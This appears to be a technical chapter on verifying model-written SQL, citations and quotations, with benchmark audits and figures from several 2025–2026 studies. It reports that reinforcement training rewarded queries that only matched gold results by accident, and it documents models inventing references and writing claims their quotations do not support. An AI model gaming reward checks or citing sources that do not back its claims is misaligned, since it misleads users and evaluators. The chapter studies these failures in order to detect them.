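Suppose someone asks which of Northfield's invoices in Swiss francs are more than 90 days overdue, and the query returns nothing. The program can test the filters separately to look for the cause.

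| What the program finds | Likely meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The query uses "SFr", but the currency table has only "CHF" | Wrong filter value | reject |
| 14 invoices in CHF, 6 overdue invoices, none in both groups | No such invoices | accept, if the other checks pass |
| The newest payment record is three months old | Data may be incomplete | abstain |

The second case still depends on the query defining "overdue" correctly. If the query counts the days from the wrong date, the empty result can be wrong even when both groups contain invoices. The program should therefore show the filters with the answer, for example "no CHF invoices more than 90 days past their due date", so the user can see what the query searched for.

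## Estimating whether a query answers the question

A query can pass every check on its text and its result and still answer a different question. To measure how often this happens, benchmarks such as BIRD and Spider run each query and the gold query on the same database and compare the results. The share of queries that match is called execution accuracy, and most accuracy figures for model-written SQL use this measure.

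Comparing a query's result with the gold query's result can pass an incorrect query that happens to return the same result. It can also fail a correct query when the gold query is wrong or the question has two reasonable readings.

### How two different queries can agree

The faulty join described earlier counts an invoice once for each payment. Whether a comparison with the gold query exposes it depends on the data:

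| Northfield's invoices in the test database | Gold query | Faulty join | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: 120 and 180 dollars, one payment each | 300 | 300 | accepted |
| 2025: 100 dollars in three payments, 250 in one | 350 | 550 | rejected |

BIRD's standard comparison makes accidental agreement more likely because it treats each result as a set of rows, ignoring order and repetition. A query that lists a customer three times therefore matches one that lists the customer once.

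Accidental matches also affect training, because developers often reward a model whenever its query returns the gold result. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes a gold query that averaged order totals and a generated query that averaged the prices of single order lines. Both returned the same result because each of the customer's orders had only one line. An equivalence checker found that 32.8 percent of the queries rewarded over 300 training steps could give a different result from the gold query on some other database.

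### Searching for a database that separates them

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of search to score benchmarks. The program looks for a small database on which the generated query and the gold query return different results.

Suppose the question is which invoices are over 200 dollars. The gold query uses `amount > 200` and the generated one uses `amount >= 200`. On Northfield's 2025 invoices, both return only the 250-dollar invoice. SpotIt would start with a one-row table whose amount is an unknown, *x*. The first query returns the row if *x* > 200, and the second if *x* ≥ 200. SpotIt passes these conditions to a solver, which searches for a value that makes one true and the other false, and finds *x* = 200.

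If one row per table isn't enough, the program tries two, and so on up to five. The faulty join gives a wrong result only when an invoice has at least two payments, so the search would expose it at two rows per table. SpotIt then runs both queries on the database it found, using ordinary database software, to confirm that the results differ. They did in 93 to 96 percent of cases, and finding a database took less than four seconds on average.

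Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this to ten systems on BIRD's development set, which has about 1,500 questions with published gold queries. They also tested each system on the databases found for the others. All ten scores fell by 10 to 14 points, and the ranking near the top changed.

| System | Execution accuracy | Rank | After SpotIt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.3% | 1 | 57.8% | 4 |
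| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.1% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.0% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL 7B | 69.2% | 5 | 58.0% | 3 |

SpotIt shows that two queries differ but not which one is wrong, so the lower scores are not better estimates of accuracy. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences for CSC-SQL 32B by hand. The gold query was at fault in 64 percent of them, the generated query was at fault in 26 percent, and the question was ambiguous in 10 percent.

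One gold query was meant to exclude patients whose test result was "-" or "+-", but its condition was `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only "-". On BIRD's database, it happened to return the same date of birth as a correct query.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much accidental agreement inflates a score. SpotIt found differences for 207 of the CSC-SQL 32B queries that had matched the gold result. If 26 percent of those were really wrong, that is about 54 queries, or 3.5 points of the system's 71.3 percent score. The sample of 50 is small, so the true figure could plausibly be between 2 and 5.5 points.

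A search that finds no difference between two queries doesn't prove that they are equivalent. *VeriPIE* (2026), which uses a similar search to choose between candidate queries, notes that the result holds only within the size limit and the solver's model of SQL. SpotIt also counts a query as correct when the search times out or the query uses a feature the solver cannot handle, such as ranking functions.

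A difference may also be irrelevant in practice. If Northfield never accepted payment in instalments, the faulty join would always give the right total, so a database with three payments for one invoice would not reveal a real error. According to *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026), a later version called SpotIt+ lets users add such rules to the search.

### Correct queries that fail the comparison

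The opposite mistake seems to be more common. Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, had two experts judge each generated query independently and kept the 585 queries on which both experts agreed. Comparison with the gold query gave the same verdict as the experts on just 55.9 percent of them. The published agreement statistics fit only one set of counts:

| | Matches gold result | Differs from gold result |
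|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to experts | 171 | 255 |
| Wrong, according to experts | 3 | 156 |

A match was therefore good evidence that a query was correct, but a mismatch was weak evidence that it was wrong. The proportions will not hold elsewhere, because the sample must have contained an unusually large share of mismatches. Only 30 percent of its queries matched the gold result, far fewer than is usual for the systems that wrote them.

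Pei and colleagues then built a scoring method in which a reasoning model first judges the query without seeing the gold query. A second step uses the gold query to challenge that judgement. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the method agreed with the experts on 91.8 percent of the 585 queries. On BIRD Mini-Dev, it raised GPT-5's score from 55.7 to 88.9 percent. Models trained on the benchmark's examples gained less, and CodeS-15B's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0 percent. Pei and colleagues attribute this to the training, which teaches models the benchmark's conventions, such as which columns to return, and so helps them match the gold result.

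### Errors in the benchmarks

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and their colleagues (2026) measured how often the reference material is wrong. They used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples, checked every flag by hand, and then looked for similar errors in other examples. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8 percent). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with much larger databases, they found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with published gold queries (62.8 percent).

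| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example from BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't follow the question | 77 | 37 | `BETWEEN` includes the limits, but the question excludes them |
| Data or schema misunderstood | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, and the query doesn't add them up |
| Wrong subject knowledge | 28 | 9 | Age is the difference between two years, whether or not the birthday has passed |
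| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a column for the diagnosis |

Some examples contain more than one kind of error. The most common kind includes joins that repeat rows, so the people who wrote the gold queries made the same mistake that models make with Northfield's invoices.

Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and scored 16 systems on both the original and corrected sets. Scores changed by −7 to +31 percent relative to the originals. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent, moving from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh.

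A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The rankings on the original 100 questions and on the full development set had a correlation of 0.85, so the sample was reasonably representative. The correlation was only 0.32 between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of those 100 questions. The corrected ranking is also uncertain, because a score near 70 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

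*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of BIRD with error rates from 7 to 53 percent and attributes the spread to different methods and definitions of an error. Zhou and colleagues found errors in 34 percent of the 200 random questions they checked from BIRD's development set. Using an automatic detector calibrated on such samples, they estimate error rates of about 37 percent for the whole set and 27 percent for Spider's development set. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 examples, about 27 percent of BIRD's development set. Even careful readers disagree about what counts as an error; the two doctoral students who labelled examples for *SALUS* initially agreed on 86 percent of them.

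The benchmarks' maintainers have fixed some of these errors. Spider 2.0's team updated its gold queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy, so the 62.8 percent rate applies to the older version. BIRD's team released a revised development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found.

### What a quoted accuracy figure means

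Execution accuracy measures how often a system agrees with a particular set of gold queries on particular databases. If 37 percent of the gold queries are wrong, a system that matched only the correct ones could score at most 63 percent. The best development score that Klopfenstein and colleagues found on BIRD's leaderboard was 76.1 percent, so if the estimate is right, at least 13 of those points came from questions with faulty gold queries.

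Some of these matches are harmless, because a flawed gold query can still return the right rows on the test database. Others occur because a system makes the same mistake as the people who wrote the gold queries. When Jin and Zhu corrected gold queries that had left out `DISTINCT` in a count, CodeS lost points for leaving it out too. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* reports that, in the training experiment with Kimi-K2.6 and similar models, a model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

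Zhou and colleagues estimate that errors in the references make score gaps of up to 5.09 points on BIRD's development set unreliable, and that the top system cannot be distinguished from the next 20. PV-SQL's gains of about three points from probing and repair, described earlier, are smaller than that.

Among newer systems, Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.0 percent on BIRD, compared with about 72.8 for GPT-5.5 and 70.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. If the 5.09-point margin also applies to these scores, Gemini-SQL2's lead is real, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

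A score of 80 percent also doesn't mean that one answer in five is wrong, because the benchmark's reference answers can contain errors. On a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, a version of Kimi-K2.6 trained on checked examples scored 93.8 percent with a single attempt per question. BIRD lists human performance as 92.96 percent, although that figure comes from different questions. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark's version, the method of comparison, and whether anyone has corrected the references. A company choosing a system for its own database learns more from testing it on a few hundred of its own questions with carefully checked answers than from a benchmark score.

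### Which signals predict a correct query

In ordinary use there is no gold query to compare against, so a program has to estimate from other evidence whether a query is correct. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, July 2026) compares several such signals. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and Richardson scored the query it wrote most often. That query's result matched the gold result for only 45.1 percent of the questions.

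Richardson measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct queries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct query with a wrong one, and the correct query scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair counts as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

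| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Its tables and columns resemble the question's wording | 0.553 |
| Other samples return the same result | 0.613 |
| Other samples have the same structure | 0.619 |
| The model gave its own query a high probability | 0.669 |
| Other samples have identical text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges it correct | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o judges it correct | 0.770 |
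| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges it correct | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

Checking whether a query ran and returned rows was no better than chance at identifying correct queries, because wrong queries often do both. The check is still worth making because a query that fails to run is unusable.

Agreement among samples helps a little, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Richardson found this especially on simpler questions. If all eight samples contain the faulty join, they all return 550.

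A judge can examine the calculation, where most of the errors were. The number of joins hardly affected accuracy, but only 27.7 percent of queries were right when the gold query needed arithmetic such as a ratio or percentage. GPT-4o was good at spotting wrong queries among these arithmetic queries, with an AUROC of 0.813. On queries that group rows, its AUROC was only 0.609, slightly below that of agreement among samples. A judge is therefore a poor substitute for a fixed check on what each row represents.

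Combining the two best judges worked better than using either alone because they made different mistakes, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.43. Richardson fitted the combination on some of the questions and tested it on others, so anyone who copies the method needs a set of queries already known to be right or wrong.

Asking the model to review its own queries was much less useful. After one round of review, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1 to 46.8 percent, but the model gave 99 percent of the revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9.

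GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which generated the queries, are small and well behind current models. Newer models make fewer and probably subtler errors, which may be harder to detect. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC as a judge fell from 0.724 to 0.677 when GPT-4.1-mini generated the queries. Richardson concludes that the judge should be at least as strong as the model it checks.

Richardson defined a correct query as one whose result matches BIRD's gold result, so errors in the benchmark also affect these scores. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 percent of the matching queries are actually wrong and 30 percent of the others are actually right. A perfect judge that answered only yes or no would then accept 95 percent of the first group and reject 70 percent of the second. Its AUROC would be the average of the two, 0.825. A score near 0.82 could therefore partly reflect faulty references instead of weak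 judges.

### Numbers that stand for revenue

Databases in public benchmarks mostly store readable values such as "USA". Large financial databases often store numeric codes for currencies, periods or accounting items, and list their meanings in a separate table. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, October 2026) studied two such databases at Kensho, which sells financial data services. It reported results for 359 questions from six months of real use, for which experts wrote gold queries.

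One question asked for Nvidia's revenue from 2020 to 2025. The gold query joins seven tables and filters on the years and on three identifiers:

| Column | Required value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `companyId` | 32307 | Nvidia |
| `dataItemId` | 28 | Total revenue |
| `periodTypeId` | 1 | Annual figures |

If a model writes 2 instead of 1 for the period type, the query selects quarterly figures. It still runs and returns real revenue figures for the right company.

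Sehanobish and colleagues compared their system, FLINT, with seven published systems and with simple prompts, all using Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for selected systems on company accounts and on transactions such as mergers.

| System | Accounts | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude without examples | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| Claude with three examples | 38.0 | 42.8 |
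| CHESS, ten candidate queries | 35.6 | 49.6 |
| ReFoRCE | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| FLINT | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| FLINT without its lookup step | 54.8 | 33.3 |

Over 99 percent of the queries ran, yet none of the other systems answered even half of the questions correctly. The main cause of errors was wrong identifiers in the filters. The paper gives their share of errors as 76 to 96 percent in its introduction, but as 64 to 96 percent in its later analysis of the accounts questions. On transactions, one system's share was only 46 percent. These figures count every wrong answer with at least one wrong identifier, so some of those queries may also have had other faults.

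FLINT's lookup step reads the tables that define the identifiers and has the model choose among likely matches. This step alone isn't enough. DAIL-SQL, one of the published systems, had the same lookup step but got every required identifier right in only 21 percent of the accounts questions. It lacked the written rules that FLINT uses to decide, for instance, whether "revenue" means total or net revenue. FLINT also had 45 expert-written worked examples for these two databases.

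The large gap between FLINT and the other systems therefore shows the value of knowing a particular database more than the superiority of one general method. Kensho has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that uses FLINT. Its staff also adapted the competing systems, giving some of them extra help but leaving out one system's method for looking up stored values.

The scoring was more lenient than BIRD's. Fixed rules handled about 60 percent of the comparisons, and a language model handled the rest. People reviewed a sample of 50 of the model's decisions and agreed with 47. Errors at that rate could shift the scores by a few points, but FLINT led the best competitor by more than 15 points.

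All 117 of FLINT's wrong queries also ran. In 71, FLINT used the right tables but returned the wrong columns, for example an adjusted closing price when the question called for a different stock price. In many of these, the requested values were present and only a minor column was missing or extra. Counting those as correct would raise FLINT's accuracy to about 85 percent on accounts and 76 percent on transactions, according to the team's own review.

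## Verifying citations and quotations

A program can test a query against its database, but to check a citation, it first has to find the cited document. The document may not exist, may not contain the words the model quotes, or may not support the model's statement. Checking for each of these problems requires different evidence.

| Question | What the checker needs | What decides |
|---|---|---|
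| Does the source exist? | A catalogue of publications or a working web address | Fixed code, though some cases stay open |
| Does it contain the quoted words or number? | The full text | Fixed code |
| Does it support the claim? | The claim and the relevant passage | A person or a language model |

For models that can search the web, most failures now occur at the third question. A citation that passes all three may still point to an unreliable source. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no benchmark that tests every step from the claim to the reliability of the source.

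### Looking up a reference

To find out whether a cited article exists, a program:

1. splits the reference into title, authors, year, journal and identifier;
2. follows the identifier, if there is one;
3. searches one or more catalogues for the title;
4. compares the cited details with each record it finds;
5. sorts the reference into found, not found or unresolved.

Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page. Programs can search for titles in Crossref, which registers many DOIs, and in large academic catalogues such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.

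A working DOI may belong to a different article, so checking that it resolves does not verify the citation. In 2025 Australia's communications minister published a report on technology for checking ages online. The Guardian later found six faulty references in one part of it, according to the Czech news site Týden.cz (*Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace*, 2026). Some DOIs led to no article, and others led to different articles. The report's writers say they used ChatGPT to edit text but not to produce references.

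The program therefore has to compare the title that the DOI leads to with the cited title. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model checks the citation again when an identifier leads to a real paper with a different title.

To check a citation to a web page, the program requests the page's address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) sorts the results into four verdicts with the help of the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

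| What happens | Archived copy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads | not needed | live |
| The server reports "not found" | yes | dead, but once existed |
| The server reports "not found" | no | probably invented |
| Access blocked, no reply or another error | not checked | unknown |

The last verdict matters because many publishers block automated requests. When Rao and colleagues retried blocked addresses in an automated browser, 99.7 percent were live.

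Across ten now-outdated systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 3 to 13 percent of the cited web addresses had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues left out blocked pages, so they call these rates lower bounds. But the web archive they used to check the addresses has no copies of some real pages, so the rates could also be too high.

Such a check uses few resources and is effective. When GPT-5.1 could call it as a tool, the share of its web addresses that failed to load fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept returning addresses that the tool had already flagged, so it is safer to have the program remove them.

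### A match score worked by hand

Details in a reference often differ slightly from the catalogue, so the program needs a rule for how much difference to allow. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, score each catalogue record as follows:

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap of the authors' surnames and *v* the similarity of the journal names, each from 0 to 1. The year score *y* is 1 if the years match, 0.5 if they differ by one and 0 otherwise. A reference counts as existing if its score is at least 0.85 and as fabricated if its score is below 0.60 or the search finds nothing. References with scores in between are unresolved.

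Suppose the catalogue lists a fictional article, "Rounding in Company Accounts" (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2021). The table gives rounded similarity scores between six references and this article.

| What the model wrote | *t* | *a* | *y* | *v* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | existing |
| One of the two authors invented | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | existing |
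| Both authors invented | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | unresolved |
| A real draft from 2018, in another series | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | unresolved |
| Invented title, real authors | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | unresolved |
| Invented title and authors | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | fabricated |

A weighted sum lets a strong match in one field make up for a weak match in another. The reference with one invented author passes, and the genuine draft scores the same as the reference with two invented authors. If all the other details match, a title needs a similarity of only 0.75 to pass, since 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 = 0.85.

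The title measure is also lenient. It ignores word order and, in common implementations, gives the maximum score if one title contains every word of the other. An invented article called "Rounding in Company Accounts of Nordic Banks" would therefore get *t* = 1.

A stricter rule requires every field of a citation to match. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule, with some tolerance for authors' names and for papers that first appeared as drafts. The rule would catch a single invented author, but each tolerance must be defined separately.

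A program can also report the result for each field separately, so an editor knows whether to correct a year or delete the reference. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a tool that first uses fixed code to standardise details such as capital letters, punctuation and known journal abbreviations. If every field then matches a record, the reference passes, and language models judge the remaining cases.

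### How the programs compare with people

Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 references by hand, drawing some from each of the program's three labels.

| Program's label | People: existing | People: unresolved | People: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The program and the people agreed on 75 references. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Given the row and column totals, the expected share is 0.32 × 0.37 + 0.35 × 0.18 + 0.33 × 0.45 = 0.33. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is

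(0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.63.

The program was much more reliable when it reached a decision. If "existing" means accept and "unresolved" means abstain, its accepted-claim precision was 97 percent (31 of 32) and its coverage was 65 percent. But 16 of the 35 unresolved references were fabricated, so a person needs to check any reference the program leaves unresolved.

Tools that also use language models and web search may find more fabricated references. CiteTracer flagged 97.1 percent of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. The set contained no genuine references, so the test did not measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags them. Shi and colleagues tested a commercial detector from GPTZero, which flagged only 338 of 467 fabricated references from real papers (72 percent).

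Zhao, Tang and Qian collected references from four older models without web access. Their results show that passing a format rule is weak evidence that a cited paper exists. When the prompt allowed only papers from a given range of recent years, 98.5 percent of Claude Sonnet's references fell within the range, so a check on the year would have passed nearly all of them. Yet only 12 percent of the references matched a real paper, down from 38 percent without the restriction.

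### Why a missing reference may be real

No catalogue is complete, and a finance report may cite a company filing, a regulator's notice or a news story that academic catalogues do not list. The program may also misread a title in a PDF and then search for the wrong words.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a program to compare references from ten models with three catalogues. GPT-4.1-mini then used web search to recheck 75 references that the program had labelled as invented, and found that 8 were real. No person reviewed this second check, so the count is uncertain.

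A failed lookup was strong evidence of invention in Naser's test, because the models, which also worked from memory, invented between 11 and 57 percent of their references. Invented references are much rarer in papers by human researchers, so a larger share of failed lookups there are false alarms.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The first search failed for 4.9 percent of them, often because the source was not academic or the program had misread the title. Removing non-academic sources and correcting titles reduced this to 1.54 percent. They then searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched.

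Some references went unmatched even in papers written before ChatGPT existed, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the later excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess reached 0.39 percent of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. A program that flagged every reference as invented when the first search failed would have been wrong most of the time on arXiv.

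If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections in the study would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025. Zhao, Wang and colleagues consider this conservative because they looked only for titles that do not exist. The method estimates a total and cannot show whether any particular reference is invented.

The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, so checking only a few references per paper could easily miss them. Journals also removed few of them. The published versions of a set of biology preprints still contained 85.3 percent of the preprints' invented references.

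### Invented studies in a report to a government

Invented references tend to name productive, widely cited researchers, which makes them look credible. For example, a report on the shortage of nurses and doctors that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador attributed several nonexistent studies to real researchers, according to the Fortune article *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025).

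The report cost 1.6 million dollars. In August 2026 a watchdog said it could not investigate Deloitte's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to the news outlet investigating the report.

Searching for the authors' names would have found real people, so the titles needed checking. In the match score above, the names add at most 0.20, so the check would usually classify a reference with an invented title as unresolved or fabricated. Looking up each title takes seconds and works the same way whether a person or a model invented the study.

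Checking references against a catalogue can expose fake ones, but finding wrong sums requires arithmetic checks like those described earlier. An AI-aided Deloitte report on universities contained both faults, and Western Australia is seeking a refund, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*.

### Searching for the quoted words

Once the program has the right document, it can search the text for the quotation. An exact search often fails for trivial reasons, such as a curly quotation mark or a word split across two lines. The program therefore normalises both texts first:

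```python
import re, unicodedata

def normalise(text):
    text = re.sub("[⁰¹²³⁴-⁹]", "", text)                # footnote marks
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text).lower()   # joined letters, odd spaces
    text = re.sub("[‐‑‒–—−]", "-", text)                 # dashes and minus signs
    text = re.sub("[‘’]", "'", text)
    text = re.sub("[“”]", '"', text)
    text = re.sub(r"(?<=[a-z])-\s*\n\s*(?=[a-z])", "", text)  # split words
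    return re.sub(r"\s+", " ", text).strip()

found = normalise(quote) in normalise(source)
```

The first step has to come before the second because the second turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2. If a footnote mark after 412.6 were still there, the number would become 412.62. Some PDF readers introduce the same error when they extract the text, and this code cannot repair it.

The rule for split words correctly joins "operat-" and "ing", but it also wrongly turns "long-term" into "longterm" if the line breaks at the hyphen. A program can handle both cases by searching with and without this step.

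Normalisation should not remove all punctuation. If it does, 41.26 and 412.6 both become 4126, and a loss written as (14.4) looks the same as a gain of 14.4.

If the claim contains a number, the quotation should contain it too. The program has to compare complete numbers, because a simple text search finds 12.6 inside 412.6. It should also check whether the document uses commas for thousands or for decimals, and treat 1,250 and 1250 as equal only if they are for thousands.

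Quotations with omissions need stricter rules. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the same order. Suppose the source reads, "We expect revenue to grow in Europe but operating expenses to fall sharply." The quotation "We expect revenue … to fall sharply" would pass, although it reverses the revenue forecast.

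Their rule also ignores fragments shorter than ten characters. The fragment "fell 9.9%" has nine, so an invented figure could pass if it sits between two longer fragments. This hardly affects their results, because most of the models they tested used almost no ellipses. In financial work, it is safer to reject quotations with omissions and ask for separate quotations instead.

### A true quotation that misleads

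An exact quotation can still mislead if the model leaves out a qualifier. Suppose Northfield's report says:

> Excluding relocation costs of 22.0 million dollars, operating expenses fell 1.9 percent.

A model writes that Northfield's operating expenses fell and quotes "operating expenses fell 1.9 percent". The words and the number are in the report, so the quotation passes the check. But total operating expenses rose 3.6 percent, from 398.2 to 412.6 million dollars.

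A program can reduce this risk by extending every quotation to the full sentence, which here restores the words about relocation costs. It cannot do much about a qualifier in a footnote or the next paragraph.

Tables cause a similar difficulty because a row rarely makes sense without its header. The row "Operating expenses 412.6 398.2" gives neither the years nor the unit, so a model can copy a number correctly but give it the wrong year or unit. The program should store and show each table figure with its row label, column header and any note about units.

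Some evidence suggests that such losses of context are uncommon but not negligible. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested short extracts that two research systems had copied from web pages. A language model judged that 3.8 percent of one system's extracts and 6.4 percent of the other's had lost context they needed, about seven extracts in each case.

### Exact quotes in clinical answers

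Zhang and colleagues measured how often exact quotations support the claims beside them. They gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, with relevant sections from four clinical guidelines. Each model had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Fixed code checked the quotations, and a language model judged whether each one supported every point of its claim.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | After adding evidence from the same sections |
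|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Strong models rarely misquoted, but many of their claims included details missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting in the twelfth week. The quotation included the dose but not the starting week.

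Most of these claims were probably not false. Across all 14 models, the judge found only two claims contradicted by their exact quotations. The last column also shows that the missing evidence was often in the sections the model had read. The models failed to select the right text to quote, so a reader still cannot confirm the claims from the quotations.

Longer claims were fully supported less often, since they contain more points to support. For Claude Opus 5, quotations fully supported 59 percent of claims under 25 words but only 28 percent of those with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length, so length is not the only factor.

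GPT-4o-mini wrote each question from a section of the guidelines, so the guidelines could usually answer it, which favoured the models. Results varied between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1 percent in the first run and about 43 percent in two others. An explicit instruction to support every point with quotations raised most scores but did not close the gap.

### Judging whether the source supports the claim

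An entailment model is one of two kinds of program that can check whether a passage supports a claim. It is a classifier that estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "operating expenses rose from 398.2 to 412.6 million dollars" implies that expenses rose, contradicts a claim that they fell, and neither implies nor contradicts a claim about why they rose. The checker accepts the claim if the probability that the passage implies it is above a chosen threshold.

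An LLM judge receives the same two texts along with written instructions. It can follow detailed rules, such as counting partial support as failure, and can explain its verdict.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same claim and passage because its output is usually partly random. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts. The score also depends on which judge is used. One judge found that Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations fully supported 73.5 percent of claims, and another put the figure at 67.6 percent.

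A fixed copy of an entailment model can return the same score every time, but the score comes from patterns in the training data, so a failing score does not show that the claim broke a stated rule. A new version of the model or a different threshold may also reverse the result.

Judges can still be accurate enough to be useful. On 70 claims, the main judge in the clinical study agreed with two human readers almost as well as they agreed with each other. The judge's kappas with the two readers were 0.86 and 0.81, and the kappa between the readers was 0.85. Both readers co-wrote the study.

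Before a judge sees a claim, fixed code can check that every number in it appears in the quotation or follows from numbers there by a stated calculation. This check would have flagged the aspirin claim, because the quotation contains 81 but not 12. It would not catch a model changing "may" to "must" or applying a finding about diabetics to all patients.

### Support rates for research agents

Research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. Fixed code extracted each claim with its web address and tested the link. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

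| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence for a specific claim. How well a model cites without web access also does not predict how well it cites with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the most references in Naser's test, which had no web access, and GPT-5 mini the fewest, but Haiku did far better here, with web access.

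The support rates may be too low. The judge failed a claim if the page did not mention it or the verdict was uncertain, so a failed claim could still be true. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down.

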